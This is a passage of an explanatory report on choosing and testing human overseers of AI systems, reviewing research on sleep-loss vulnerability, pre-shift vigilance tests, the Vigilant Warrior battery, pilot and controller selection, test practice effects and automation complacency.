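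Vulnerability would be even harder to predict among shortlisted candidates who already perform well. When the researchers repeated the analysis on the 60 people who had lapsed no more than twice per daytime test, accuracy fell to between 57 and 64 percent, compared with 50 percent for classifying everyone as intermediate. The models still identified about 12 of the 15 most vulnerable people in this group, but they also flagged around 11 others. Rested performance evidently helps predict vulnerability, mainly because people who are a little erratic when rested become much more so when tired. But the prediction is too weak to justify telling a particular candidate that they cannot cope with night work.

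A genetic test is also unlikely to help soon. Chua, Sullivan and colleagues cite a twin study that put the heritability of lapses during sleep loss at .83, so genes clearly matter. But in 2014 Chua, Yeo and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet identified specific genes with a reliable effect.

### Whether people know how tired they are

Asking people how sleepy they are after losing sleep would not reliably identify those who perform worst, though it would be cheaper than any test. People's ratings are fairly consistent, about as stable as lapses in most of the studies in the table above. But in Dennis and colleagues' study, sleepiness correlated only .29 with lapses after total sleep loss and .27 after the short nights, neither distinguishable from zero in samples of that size. Van Dongen and colleagues also found that ratings of sleepiness, fatigue and mood clustered together, separately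 from PVT performance.

An experiment with modafinil, a stimulant for narcolepsy that some air forces allow exhausted pilots to take, adds to these doubts. Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2025), in *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, gave 11 Belgian student pilots the drug on one sleepless night and a placebo on another, ten days apart. The pilots took ten-minute PVTs at home around the clock. At 4 a.m. they averaged a reaction time of 383 milliseconds and 12 lapses on the placebo, compared with 333 milliseconds and 3 lapses on the drug.

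The researchers calculated each pilot's benefit at each hour by subtracting the result on the drug from the result on the placebo. For reaction time, the ICC of this benefit was .90, so a pilot who gained a lot at one hour also gained a lot at the others. For sleepiness it was .19. The drug's effect on how sleepy a pilot felt varied so much from hour to hour that a single hour's result was a poor guide to its usual effect on that pilot's sleepiness, let alone to its effect on their reaction time.

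The ICC of .90 is weaker evidence of a trait than it appears, because each pilot took the drug on only one night. A pilot who was unusually tired on the placebo night would seem to benefit more from the drug at every hour, so the ICC would be high even if the drug helped every pilot equally. To establish a trait, the researchers would have had to repeat both nights.

Before each test, the pilots also predicted how well they would do. On the placebo, those who expected to do well reacted somewhat faster (a correlation of −.35 with reaction time), and the pilots' ratings immediately after the test were a little more accurate (−.47). On the drug, neither correlation remained. Van Cutsem and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overconfidence, but also note that the drug kept reaction times nearly constant, which left little for the pilots to predict. All 11 had correctly guessed which night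 they took the drug, so they may have rated themselves according to what they thought it should do.

Self-reports still have some value, because people notice large changes in themselves. In the three-week experiment, average alertness ratings fell between the best and worst times from 74 to 42 among the controls and from 83 to 29 among the sleep-restricted. A report of feeling much worse than usual therefore deserves to be taken seriously, but an overseer who reports feeling fine may still be unfit. Employers also cannot use these ratings to decide which of two people will cope better with a night shift.

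### Testing people before a shift

A fitness-for-duty test removes the need to predict who is vulnerable to sleep loss. The ten-minute psychomotor vigilance test (PVT) is long for the start of a shift, so employers mostly use a three-minute version. Basner (2011) found that the shorter test tracked the longer one through both total and partial sleep loss, but its effect sizes were about twice as large for total loss. It is therefore better at detecting a night without sleep than a week of short sleep. The review *Occupation-Induced Fatigue and Impacts on Emergency First Responders* reports that, in one study, the PVT was more sensitive to fatigue than the three other tests compared.

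*Use of the psychomotor vigilance test to aid in the selection of risk controls* (Mollicone, Kan and colleagues, 2023) describes how an American air ambulance company introduced the short test. Over 19 months, 1,061 pilots, nurses, paramedics, mechanics and control-centre staff took it on a tablet before, after and sometimes during their shifts. A lapse was any reaction slower than 355 milliseconds, and a test with 12 or more lapses and false starts combined counted as a failure. Of the 95,493 tests analysed, 2.1 percent were failures. Crew saw their results and could take themselves off duty, but a failure had no automatic consequence. Before each shift, people also reported how long they had slept.

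| Sleep in the past 24 hours | Tests before a shift | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 4 hours | 951 | 4.5% |
| 4 to 7 hours | 26,323 | 2.4% |
| 7 to 9 hours | 27,340 | 1.5% |
| More than 9 hours | 2,333 | 2.3% |

People who had slept less than four hours failed the test three times as often as those who had slept seven to nine, which shows that the scores respond to sleep. Mollicone and colleagues also take this as evidence that the test works in practice. But more than 95 percent of those with under four hours of sleep passed, and people who had slept seven to nine hours accounted for over a third of all failures before a shift. Those who passed on so little sleep may have been resilient and fit to work, but there is no way to tell from these data because the study has no record of errors or accidents to compare with the scores.

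The pass mark was also lenient. A crew member could pass with 8 to 11 errors, which the researchers say is roughly what people make after more than 16 hours awake or with a blood alcohol level of 0.04 percent. The researchers also discarded 3.1 percent of tests as unusable, more than the share that failed. Some were discarded because the person's average reaction time was over a second, which may mean the person had put the tablet down or was falling asleep. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for the company that sells the software.

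Short tests are also weak because a tired person can make an effort for three minutes. Chua, Sullivan and colleagues note that effort on the PVT responds to rewards. An employee who will lose a day's pay by failing has a strong reason to concentrate harder during the test than anyone can for eight hours.

Even an accurate pass soon goes out of date. The student pilots on the placebo averaged 4 lapses at 8 p.m., when a night shift might begin, 3 at 10 p.m., 5 at midnight, 9 at 2 a.m. and 12 at 4 a.m. A pass at 8 p.m. would have described them fairly well for about four hours and badly after that. In the air ambulance company, crew failed 2.0 percent of tests at the start of a shift and 3.7 percent in the middle, but they took the mid-shift tests after night flights, so the hour probably explains part of the rise. A pass from a morning test before a day shift should stay accurate for longer,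 because the body clock promotes alertness during the day.

Repeating the test during the shift is a remedy, but the person has to stop work to take it. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* points out that a controller cannot give several uninterrupted minutes to a PVT without neglecting the traffic. For overseers of AI, repeat testing is practical only during breaks or if somebody else takes over.

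### Limiting hours instead

Rules on working hours address the causes of fatigue by capping shift length, guaranteeing time off between shifts or restricting consecutive nights. Because the rules apply to everyone, no one has to predict who is vulnerable to fatigue or detect who is impaired on the day.

A schedule that lets people sleep is usually a better starting point than selection, because it prevents far more lapses and helps vulnerable people most. As a rough comparison, suppose an employer needs people to work through the night without sleep and rejects every candidate whom a PVT taken while rested flags as vulnerable. On the figures for the 160 young adults, this would turn away about a quarter of the candidates and reduce the share of vulnerable people from 25 percent of candidates to about 10 percent of those hired. But most of those hired would be in the intermediate group, who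 averaged between 14 and 30 lapses per ten-minute test during the night. Rested people have two or three lapses in a 20-minute test.

Direct evidence that the limits themselves work is harder to find in the air ambulance data. Pilots, who worked 12-hour shifts under federal aviation rules, failed only 0.8 percent of their tests. Paramedics and nurses, who usually worked 24-hour shifts, failed 2.8 and 3.5 percent. Shift length may not explain the difference, because the control-centre staff also worked 12 hours at a time and had the highest failure rate, at 4.2 percent. Pilots may have faster reactions, and many of the nurses and paramedics had second jobs.

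Limits on working hours can give people time to sleep but cannot make them use it, as second jobs also show. At this company, workers had slept less than seven hours before nearly half of their shifts. The same limit will also be too lax for some people and needlessly strict for others. A fitness test can catch some of the people the limits fail to protect. It would probably catch more if the employer compared each score with that person's own record, because with a fixed pass mark of 12 errors, someone who normally makes one error can make ten and still start work.

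## Test batteries built to predict vigilance

Working hours and sleep explain only part of why some monitors catch more than others, since rested people also differ. Psychologists have spent decades looking for a quick, cheap test, ideally a questionnaire, to predict who will do well.

### The search for a single predictor

Many traits have been linked to better vigilance in at least one experiment, and *Vigilant Warrior™* (Weldon and Shingledecker, 2009) lists the main ones. Introverts outperformed extraverts, optimists outperformed pessimists, and people who believe they control what happens to them outperformed those who attribute it to outside forces. People prone to boredom appeared to be poorer monitors, as did people with high scores on the Cognitive Failures Questionnaire, which measures everyday absent-mindedness. The high scorers also found the work more demanding.

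These findings proved of little use for selecting people. Roy Davies and Raja Parasuraman reviewed the research in 1982 and called its practical implications "disappointing" (cited in Matthews, Warm and Smith, 2017, *Task Engagement and Attentional Resources*). *Selection For Vigilance Assignments* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues, 2011) likewise concluded that attempts to select people on a single dimension, such as sensory acuity, aptitude, sex, age or personality, had been ineffective.

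Later evidence has supported ability more than personality as a predictor of vigilance. Matthews and colleagues (2017) describe general mental ability as playing a stronger role than it seemed to in 1982, which fits the strong correlation between attention and fluid intelligence among the students who took 24 tests twice. Tests of attention control may be even more useful. Mashburn et al. (2024) found that these tests predicted simulated work performance even after accounting for two established tests of acquired knowledge, which added no predictive power beyond that of attention control.

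Reinerman-Jones and colleagues proposed combining several kinds of measure, including how a person responds to a short, demanding task. *Diagnostic Methods for Predicting Performance Impairment During a Sustained Attention Task* (Matthews, Warm and Washburn, 2005) describes such an experiment, in which 187 students did three two-minute tasks that involved judging line lengths, holding information in memory and tracking with a control. The students then rated their state of mind and how they had coped, before spending 40 minutes watching a display that resembled air traffic control. Those who had felt engaged in the short tasks, and had coped by concentrating on them rather than trying to avoid them, did better in the long one. A personality questionnaire did not predict performance in the long task.

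The researchers also used ultrasound to measure blood flow in the brain during the short tasks. The blood flow response helped to predict later vigilance, though mostly among students who rated the workload of the long task as low. An employer would struggle to use this measure because it requires a headset with ultrasound probes, and the researchers got usable readings for the right side of the brain from only about 153 of the 187 students.

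### The Vigilant Warrior battery

The US Army paid for Vigilant Warrior, a practical version of the combined approach meant to select soldiers for jobs that demand long periods of watching. Weldon worked for JXT Applications, the Ohio company that developed it.

The battery centres on a 12-minute vigilance task. Pairs of symbols, each a D, an O or a backward D, appear in quick succession against a background that makes them hard to see. In the "simultaneous" version, the person responds to any matching pair, so all the information they need is on the screen. In the "successive" version, the only target is a pair of Os, which the person has to remember and compare with each pair shown.

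The developers first gave the task to 210 psychology students, half on each version, along with many questionnaires and two ability tests. Detections fell over the 12 minutes, as they do in longer vigils. The table shows how some of the other measures correlated with the number of targets the students caught.

| Measure | Simultaneous | Successive |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary test | .08 | .29 |
| Reasoning test | .27 | .26 |
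| Engagement, rated before the task | .36 | .12 |
| Engagement, rated after the task | .46 | .40 |
| Coping by focusing on the task | .28 | .40 |
| Coping by avoidance | −.43 | −.30 |
| Absent-mindedness and mind wandering | −.10 | −.09 |
| Impulsivity | −.17 | −.13 |

With 105 students per version, a correlation smaller than about .19 could easily be chance, and none of the personality measures reached that size. The highest correlations come from questionnaires that students filled in after the task, when they had some idea of how well they had done. Someone who has just missed a lot of targets may well report feeling disengaged, so these correlations probably overstate how much engagement affects performance.

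The developers dropped the weaker items, leaving an automated battery that took 45 minutes. In the main study, 462 people took it and then spent an hour on a simulated battlefield display. Columns of vehicles moved across a map that updated every second. A tank with two gun barrels led the middle column, and the barrels were visible for a twentieth of a second at each update. In one group, 110 people had to report when the barrels differed in length (a simultaneous task). The other 352 had to report when both barrels were longer than standard (a successive task). Of the 352, 122 did the plain task, 122 also received cues about likely targets, and 108 also had to answer spoken questions about where vehicles were. Each person's score was their average sensitivity (d′) over the hour.

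Weldon and Shingledecker then used regression to estimate how much of the variation in these scores the battery could account for. Regression finds the weighted combination of predictors that best fits the results. They added the predictors one step at a time.

| Predictor, in order of entry | Added in the simultaneous version | Added in the three successive versions |
|---|---|---|
| Which successive version the person did | – | 10.4% |
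| Ability tests | 8.6% | 15.0% |
| Short vigilance task | 19.8% | 12.0% |
| Engagement after the short task | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| Total | 32.6% | 38.5% |

Personality was again unrelated to performance, and the developers left it out of the calculation. The short vigilance task provided most of the predictive power in the simultaneous version. In the successive versions, the ability tests appear to contribute more, but the developers entered them first, so all the predictive power they shared with the short task was attributed to them.

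The developers summarise the result as 33 percent or more. The "or more" is generous, because 10.4 points of the 38.5 percent come from some versions being harder than others, not from differences between people, and so don't help an employer hiring for one job. Without those points, the battery explains 28 of the remaining 90, or about 31 percent. Analysing each of the four versions separately gives shares from 24 to 44 percent, although with so few people per version, chance could produce much of that spread.

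Explaining a third of the variation is still a good result for this field. It corresponds to a correlation of .57 between predicted and actual scores, which means that about 69 percent of people in the top half on the battery would also be in the top half on the battlefield task.

### How much of the result would survive in a job

The first reason for caution is that people took the battery and the battlefield task back to back. Anyone who was ill, sleepy or uninterested during the first was probably still so during the second. Hemmerich and colleagues note that the time of day could have a similar effect, especially on evening types. These temporary conditions raise the correlation, but they would not help an employer predict in March how candidates will perform in June.

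The day-specific shares of students' PVT scores, about 7 percent from general states and 23 percent from effects on that test alone, give a rough idea of how much this might matter. Suppose the same shares applied to the battery and the battlefield task. If only the general states carried over, the correlation between sessions on different days would be about .50 instead of .57, and the battery would explain 25 percent of the variation. If the two tasks were so alike that all the day-specific variation carried over, the correlation would be .27 and the battery would explain 7 percent. A study with a few weeks between test and task would settle how large the effect is.

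Regression also overstates how well any battery predicts performance, because it chooses weights to fit the people in the sample, including chance variation in their scores. The same weights predict less well for new people. Peltier, Guillory and colleagues (2022) show how large this drop can be in *A Cognitive Test Battery as a Performance Predictor of a Complex Task*, a US Navy study meant to find a way to identify good sonar operators. They gave 24 people ten short tests, lasting half an hour in all, followed by an hour of watching gauges, tracking a target, answering radio calls and managing fuel tanks all at once. They then used a computer search to find the combination of 20 test scores that best predicted overall performance.

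The chosen combination used eight scores and accounted for 51 percent of the variation in overall performance. That figure already includes the standard correction for the number of predictors, since the test statistics imply an uncorrected fit of about 68 percent. But there are 125,970 ways to choose eight scores from 20, and with only 24 people some are bound to fit well by chance. Peltier and colleagues tested the formula by leaving out each person in turn, fitting it to the other 23 and predicting the missing person's score. The share of variation explained fell from 51 percent to 1 percent. For a second formula, which predicted how much people declined over the hour, it fell from 31 percent to 10 percent. Implausibly, the first formula also predicted lower scores for people who were more accurate on a reasoning test. In the abstract, Peltier and colleagues report the 51 and 31 percent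 and suggest that the battery may help to identify suitable operators, but they leave out the results of the check.

Vigilant Warrior is much less prone to this problem because its two analyses had 110 people for four predictors and 352 people for six. The standard correction lowers the 32.6 percent figure only to about 30 percent. The true loss would be somewhat larger, because the developers chose engagement as the strongest of several stress, coping and workload measures in the same sample and report no test on new people.

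The larger gap in the evidence is that the battery was tested against a simulation rather than the actual job. Participants kept watch for a single one-hour session with nothing at stake. In 2009 the developers wrote that the battery was undergoing extensive field tests in military settings. Neither the results of those tests nor a validation by a team without ties to the product appears to have been published. The Army may have good results that it never released, but after 17 years an employer cannot count on that.

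Independent studies of related tests have found weaker links. *Examining cognition in action* (2025) describes 356 US soldiers who took the SART and, in a separate session the same week, did a drill with a replica rifle. In the drill they had one second to shoot armed figures and hold fire at unarmed ones. Soldiers who did well on the SART were slightly better at holding fire, with a correlation of .18 overall (.22 in the first group of soldiers and .17 in the second), or about 3 percent of the variation. The drill contained only five unarmed figures, so luck must have played a large part in the scores, and a longer drill would probably have given a higher correlation. The drill also tests restraint more than vigilance.

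The same soldiers took a memory test and a matching memory drill. The correlation was .39 in the first group and .04 in the second. The first result alone might have led someone to start using the test for selection.

### Why a sample of the task predicts better than a questionnaire

A short vigilance task requires much the same abilities as a long one. The person must see well enough, tell targets from non-targets under time pressure, and keep doing so while getting tired of it. The score reflects all of these abilities, so the employer does not need to know which matters most. Airports rely on the same principle when they test applicants for baggage screening with X-ray images.

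Personality traits are linked to performance only indirectly. In the first Vigilant Warrior study, some of the traits predicted how stressed people felt and how they coped, and stress and coping were related to detections. But correlations shrink quickly when they are chained together. If a trait correlates .3 with engagement, engagement correlates .3 with detections, and the trait affects detections only through engagement, the trait will correlate only .09 with detections.

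Applicants can also tell what a questionnaire measures, which makes a good score much easier to fake than a high d′. Unlike a student volunteer, someone applying for a monitoring job has a reason to hide being easily bored.

The advantage of a task sample depends on how closely it resembles the job. In the first experiment of their 2017 paper, Matthews and colleagues had 220 students do two 12-minute tasks with flickering lines. In one, the target was a single line longer than its neighbour, and in the other it was a pair of lines that were both longer than usual. The students did both tasks on the same day with the same kind of display, and their scores on the two correlated at .59. But a statistical model that treated the tasks as measures of one ability fitted the data poorly, and one with two related abilities fitted much better. Vigilant Warrior's flashing symbols and gun barrels are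 also quite similar to each other. Neither is much like reading an AI system's answers for mistakes, so the battery's 33 percent is little evidence of how well it would select people for that work.

### Why engagement is a poor basis for hiring

Task engagement is a combination of energy, motivation and concentration, which psychologists usually measure by asking people how they feel just before or after a task. It is one of the more consistent correlates of vigilance. In the experiment with flickering lines, its correlation with the share of targets caught was about .2, whether students rated their engagement before or after the tasks. Because the ratings made beforehand also correlated with performance, the link cannot be due only to students judging their engagement by how well they had done.

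Engagement changes quickly, however. It fell by about one standard deviation over the two 12-minute tasks, so the average student finished about as engaged as a student near the 16th percentile had been at the start. In the 2005 experiment with the air traffic display, the short tasks had no effect on engagement, but the 40-minute vigil lowered it sharply. A short hiring test may therefore end before candidates show the loss of interest that an employer would want to observe.

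The second experiment in the 2017 paper shows how much engagement depends on the day. The researchers tested 204 people when healthy and again several months later, in winter, when 96 of them had a cold. Those with a cold arrived much less engaged than before and detected fewer targets throughout the 12-minute task, though their performance did not decline any faster. In the researchers' model, the drop in engagement accounted for the whole effect of the cold on detections. The researchers also had to include a link between each person's engagement on the two occasions, so some of it does persist. But an employer who screens for engagement might reject a candidate whose engagement is low only because of a cold.

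The factors that predict vigilance may change even within a session. In *The abbreviated vigilance task and its attentional contributors*, people did a short vigilance task twice with a brief break in between. Engagement, symptoms of attention deficit and the efficiency of different attention networks were all associated with performance, but the significant factors differed between the two runs.

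Employers lose little by leaving engagement out of hiring decisions. In the Vigilant Warrior study, it added only 1 to 4 percentage points once the ability tests and the short task were included. Like ratings of sleepiness, it is better suited to spotting a change in one person than to comparing people. In the cold study, half of the volunteers came from the general population of Cincinnati and half were students in Cardiff. When everyone was healthy, the Cincinnati volunteers reported considerably more engagement than the students but caught fewer targets.

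## Pilot selection and the monitoring of automation

The Vigilant Warrior battery has little track record outside the laboratory, but pilot selection has a long one. Armed forces began testing would-be pilots during the First World War, and airline pilots now spend much of a flight watching automation fly the aircraft, so aviation should be the profession most likely to have learned how to select good monitors.

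### How airlines and flight schools choose pilots

European Union rules require airlines to give pilots a psychological assessment, covering cognitive abilities, personality and social skills, before they start flying for the company. Martinussen, Lang-Ree and colleagues, in *Predicting Commercial Pilot Training Performance*, describe how the flight school at the Arctic University of Norway selects students. About 131 people apply each semester for 12 places. The school invites the 60 or so with the best grades to two days of testing, which include about three hours of written tests and another three at a computer. Candidates steer a moving marker, rotate objects in their heads, memorise digits and do a short vigilance test. About 60 percent pass everything and go on to an interview with a psychologist and a pilot.

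Lufthansa's pilot selection process has five stages: aptitude tests, coordination tests, group exercises, a simulator flight and an interview. Broach, Schroeder and Gildea (2019), in *Best Practices in Pilot Selection*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), report that about 11 percent of 305 applicants passed all five. All ten commercial test batteries compared in the review include a test of attention or vigilance.

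Researchers check whether such tests work by comparing applicants' scores with their later performance, nearly always in training. The measures are exam marks, instructors' grades, extra flying hours needed, or whether the student passed. Some airlines also use an instructor's assessment of a new pilot's first 25 to 40 hours of passenger flights. Hardly any studies have followed pilots through the years of routine flying in which an autopilot does most of the flying.

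### What the tests predict

Almamari's meta-analysis, *Multiple Test Batteries as Predictors for Pilot Performance*, combines 89 studies covering 118 separate samples, most of them military. It groups test batteries by the ability they mainly measure.

| Type of battery | Average correlation with flight performance |
|---|---|
| Work samples | .34 |
| Acquired knowledge | .19 |
| General ability | .18 |
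| Motor abilities | .17 |
| Perceptual processing | .14 |
| Controlled attention | .10 |

Work samples, which reproduce part of the job, predicted pilot performance much better than other measures, as they did in two meta-analyses from the 1990s. If a school accepted the better half of applicants on a work sample, about 61 percent of them would also be in the better half as pilots, given a correlation of .34. For a battery of tests of controlled attention, the ability to stay on a task despite distraction, the figure would be about 53 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Results also varied considerably between studies, so a single airline's results might differ considerably from these averages.

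The low figure for attention is discouraging, but it comes from training and is weak evidence about monitoring. A student learning to land with an instructor in the next seat is busy and has good reason to stay alert. Attention might matter far more on a quiet night flight ten years later, when nobody is grading. The Norwegian Air Force had a similar result with the group of computer tests that includes its vigilance test. In one study of 207 candidates, that group's correlation with passing or failing training was only .06, compared with .18 for spatial tests. This study also measured success in training, not monitoring.

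### Why the correlations look too small

Pilot schools reject applicants with poor test scores, so they can measure only how well the higher scorers fly. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it makes a test look like a weaker predictor of flying performance than it is.

Suppose a test correlates .50 with flying ability among all applicants, and a school admits the top tenth of scorers. The standard deviation of their scores is only 0.41 times that of the whole pool, and the correlation among them drops to about .23. The test screened out weak candidates well, but the remaining differences in scores are small compared with everything else that affects the students' flying.

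If researchers know how much selection has narrowed the range of scores, they can work backwards:

corrected r = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation among those admitted, and u is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those admitted. In the example u is 1/0.41, or about 2.4, and the formula turns .23 back into .50.

The correction can be very large. Martinussen and colleagues cite a study of about 400 Lufthansa applicants in which 11 tests together correlated .19 with passing or failing training. The correlation rose to .55 after the researcher corrected for range restriction and for the information lost by recording only pass or fail.

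An employer should treat such numbers with some care. The formula assumes that scores and performance are related in the same way among rejected applicants, whose performance nobody has seen, as among accepted ones. This simple version also assumes that the school selected on that one test, when in practice it used grades and an interview too. The correction also magnifies chance errors. With 400 people, chance could easily put an observed correlation of .23 anywhere from .13 to .33, and in the example above the formula would turn that range into .30 to .65.

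The corrected figure is the better guide for an employer choosing from a large and varied pool of applicants, but the smaller, uncorrected figure is more accurate for someone picking overseers from a team that has already passed the same test. Range restriction does not easily explain why attention batteries came last in the meta-analysis, because it shrinks the correlations for work samples too. It would explain the ranking only if schools had selected much more strictly on attention than on anything else.

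### From training to the job

In a meta-analysis of air traffic controller selection, selection measures correlated .50 with performance in initial training but only .18 with job performance. Range restriction may again explain part of this drop, because trainees who fail never become controllers. Supervisors' ratings are also a noisy measure of job performance. But learning the rules of air traffic control quickly differs from applying them reliably for years, and an employer who saw only the training figure would overestimate how well selection predicts job performance.

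One study of controllers found a much stronger correlation between test scores and performance. The FAA spent years in the 1990s developing a battery of eight tests and an unusually thorough set of performance measures. Among 1,029 controllers, the correlation was .51 before correction and .76 after. These controllers were already doing the job when they took the tests, so the tests did not have to predict performance years ahead. The performance score combined supervisors' ratings with a computer exercise in which controllers watched traffic scenarios and picked the best response from a list. That exercise resembles a test, which probably raised the correlation. Even so, the result suggests that some of the weak correlations in other studies come from poor measures of performance rather than poor tests.

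For pilots, Broach and colleagues found no comparable effort. They concluded that selection programmes for civilian pilots, in the United States and worldwide, "do not appear to have a strong scientific basis". The International Air Transport Association had reached the same conclusion in 2012. Broach and colleagues found evidence that the test batteries are reliable and have useful validity, but little evidence for the rest of the process. Few batteries were based on a recent analysis of what pilots do. Nearly every airline interviews candidates, but nobody had published evidence that the interviews work. The usual measure of success, passing the training, shows only that a pilot can fly to a minimum standard.

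One open question in the review is how to measure human performance when the computer does much of the flying. This is the question an employer of AI overseers would most like pilot selection to have answered.

### Applicants who practise the test

A test can also lose its value once people care enough about passing it to rehearse. About 6,000 people a year take the US Navy's aviation test battery, and the Navy trains about 1,100 pilots. Applicants can buy or download unofficial copies of parts of the battery to practice on. When the Navy added a map-reading test in September 2023, a practice version appeared in a test-preparation app within three weeks.

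In *Process-based measures in high-stakes testing*, Coyne, Jamison and colleagues (2025) show how this may be affecting the scores. They gave laboratory tests to 307 naval flight students who had all taken the official battery, mostly more than a year earlier. One laboratory test was the same as a test in the official battery. It shows an aircraft's heading and the view from its camera, and the person has to work out which of four car parks lies in a given direction.

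The students' official scores on this test correlated .03 with their scores on the same test in the laboratory. Only the laboratory scores predicted how they did in training.

| Car-park test | Ground-school grade | First flights | Primary flight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken in the laboratory | .26 | .26 | .18 |
| Taken to qualify for training | −.03 | .02 | −.03 |

Coyne and colleagues suspect that applicants had learned methods that take little spatial ability, such as subtracting the heading from the target direction or drawing a compass on scrap paper and turning it. By the time of the laboratory session, many students may have forgotten these methods and had to picture the scene. The official scores were still fairly consistent from item to item, with a reliability of .82, so the test was measuring something, but not the spatial ability the Navy wanted to measure.

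Range restriction probably accounts for some of the difference, because the Navy had selected these students on their official scores, not their laboratory ones. Coyne and colleagues did not correct for it, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the two sittings had correlated .60 among all applicants, and selection had halved the spread of official scores, the correlation would still have been about .35. The students' official scores were also close to the ceiling, averaging 43 out of 48, as one would expect if many had practised. The study has no record of who practised, though, so the role of practice remains an inference.

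The Navy's official attention test did no better. Applicants hear a different stream of letters and numbers in each ear and respond to only one ear, and their scores did not predict any of the three training results. Two new attention tests that the students had never seen predicted some of these results, with correlations of up to .29. It is unknown whether those correlations would hold after practice apps for the tests had been available for a few years. The Navy's overall scores, which also draw on tests of mathematics, reading and aviation knowledge, still predict training results, with a correlation of .47 for ground school and .26 for primary flight training.

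This is a small risk for a company that hires a few overseers a year with a private test, but a certificate that thousands of people need for work would soon attract the same apps. Candidates could memorise the errors in an error-spotting test, so the organiser would need a large supply of new items. Candidates could still practise the type of task, but practice at finding errors in realistic AI output might at least make them better at the job.

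### Watching a system that is usually right

Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated system less closely because it has been reliable. After an operator has checked an instrument a hundred times and found nothing wrong, another check seems less worthwhile than answering a message or planning the landing. Checking less usually has no bad consequences, and the operator learns this too, so nobody may be looking when the system fails. Complacency differs from a strict criterion because a complacent operator hasn't looked at the evidence at all.

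Airlines have struggled with inattentive monitoring for half a century. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet became absorbed in a faulty indicator light and did not notice that the aircraft was descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by having one pilot fly while the other, known as the pilot monitoring, watches for problems and calls out certain altitudes as the aircraft reaches them. Crews still miss problems, as in 2013, when an airliner crashed at San Francisco after its pilots failed to notice that it had become dangerously slow.

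Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, tested this arrangement. Sixteen working Boeing 747 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours each, flew in a full-motion simulator at a NASA research centre. A second pilot, working for the researchers, sat beside them and offered no unprompted help. During three of the flight segments, the participants were the pilot monitoring and had to make three altitude callouts per segment. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the flight or about something else.

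The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 percent. They showed no sign of a vigilance decrement, but the segments lasted only about 16 minutes and other duties kept interrupting the monitoring. Those duties also lowered the share of callouts made, from 82 percent when pilots were only monitoring to 42 percent when they were talking or operating equipment at the moment a callout was due.

The pilots also reported unrelated thoughts in 36 percent of the checks, and in 43 percent of those made when they had no other task. During the arrival, when one callout directly follows another, they made 91 percent of the callouts that came just before a report of being on task and 68 percent of those just before a report of mind wandering. During the approach, which leaves gaps between callouts, they made 70 percent of the callouts before on-task reports and 92 percent of those before reports of mind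 wandering.

Casner and Schooler suggest that pilots timed their daydreaming to fall in the gaps. If so, good timing might be a skill worth selecting for. But the evidence is weak, because the gaps took up most of the approach. By the paper's counts, 74 percent of the checks during the approach fell in a gap, as did 84 percent of the unrelated thoughts, so the timing was only slightly better than chance. The 92 percent figure is also based on only 13 callouts.

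The results complicate the idea that reliable automation makes people complacent. In an earlier study, Casner and Schooler had found that airline pilots often thought about other things while highly reliable automation was working well. In this study, the monitoring pilots daydreamed about as much when their colleague flew by hand, which is harder and more prone to error, as when the autopilot flew. Their role made more difference. With the automation at its highest level, both pilots were in effect watching a computer, yet participants reported unrelated thoughts in 21 percent of checks when nominally flying and 41 percent when nominally monitoring. Perhaps people pay more attention when they feel responsible for the flight.

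### Whether every pilot fails equally

UC Santa Barbara's press release, *Mission Impossible?*, states that people are unlikely to get better at watching computers "no matter how careful the selection or training", and quotes Casner calling monitoring "a job for a robot, not a human being". If that were right, there would be no point in screening overseers.

The paper itself is more cautious. Casner and Schooler ask whether airlines could select for or teach the ability to limit mind wandering, or to confine it to harmless moments. They mention other research in which people with more working memory capacity were better at keeping their minds on demanding tasks.

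Their data cannot settle whether some pilots fail more than others. Only one of the 16 made all nine callouts, which is strong evidence that everyone is fallible. But if every pilot had the same 25 percent chance of missing each callout, luck alone would give about one perfect score among 16 pilots, so the pilot with the perfect score may have been no better than the rest.

The spread of the scores is just as ambiguous. The number of misses per pilot had a standard deviation of 1.4. If all the pilots were equally good, chance alone would produce about 1.3. If half of them really missed 15 percent of callouts and the other half 35 percent, the expected figure would be about 1.55. A sample of 16 pilots is too small to distinguish between these possibilities. Ranking individual pilots would require far more callouts per pilot. Assuming the 15 and 35 percent split, a score based on nine callouts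 would have a reliability of about a third, and reaching .80 would take around 70.

The participants had also passed selection and training, and most had long careers, so they probably differ less from one another than applicants for an oversight job would. The 25 percent miss rate is more worrying in such an experienced group, because existing selection and training evidently do not prevent it. Callouts are also expected and occur every few minutes, so the study did not test whether pilots would notice a rare and unexpected failure, which is the harder part of an overseer's work.

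Selection could therefore help, but a rough calculation suggests that the benefit would be small. In the example above, pilots' true miss rates average 25 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If an airline chose the better-scoring half on a test that correlated .34 with those rates, which is how well work samples predict flying, the average would fall to about 22 percent. The study's pilots missed 18 percent of callouts when they had no competing task. Removing interruptions might not lower the miss rate that far, because busy moments may also be harder in other ways, but rearranging the work looks at least as promising as choosing better pilots.

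A test aimed directly at monitoring might do better than the existing ones. Psychologists at the German Aerospace Center, which selects pilots and air traffic controllers, have worked on one since at least 2009, when Hasse, Bruder and colleagues set out to distinguish good monitors from bad ones in *Future Ability Requirements for Human Operators in Aviation*. They track where people look while an automated system runs. In *How to measure monitoring performance of pilots and air traffic controllers* (2012), gaze length separated good from poor performers while they were orienting themselves, and the share of glances at relevant places predicted how well they did when there was something to detect. In *Eye-Tracking measurements and their link to a normative model of monitoring behaviour*, Hasse and Bruder tried the approach on applicants for controller training.

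Eye movements can be more useful than counts of missed events because a short session yields thousands of eye movements even if nothing goes wrong. That could solve the problem of having only nine callouts per pilot. For hiring, though, eye-movement measures would have to predict how people monitor on the job. As with short fitness tests before a shift, candidates may also make an effort in front of an eye tracker that they would not keep up at work.

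## Hiring and testing airport baggage screeners

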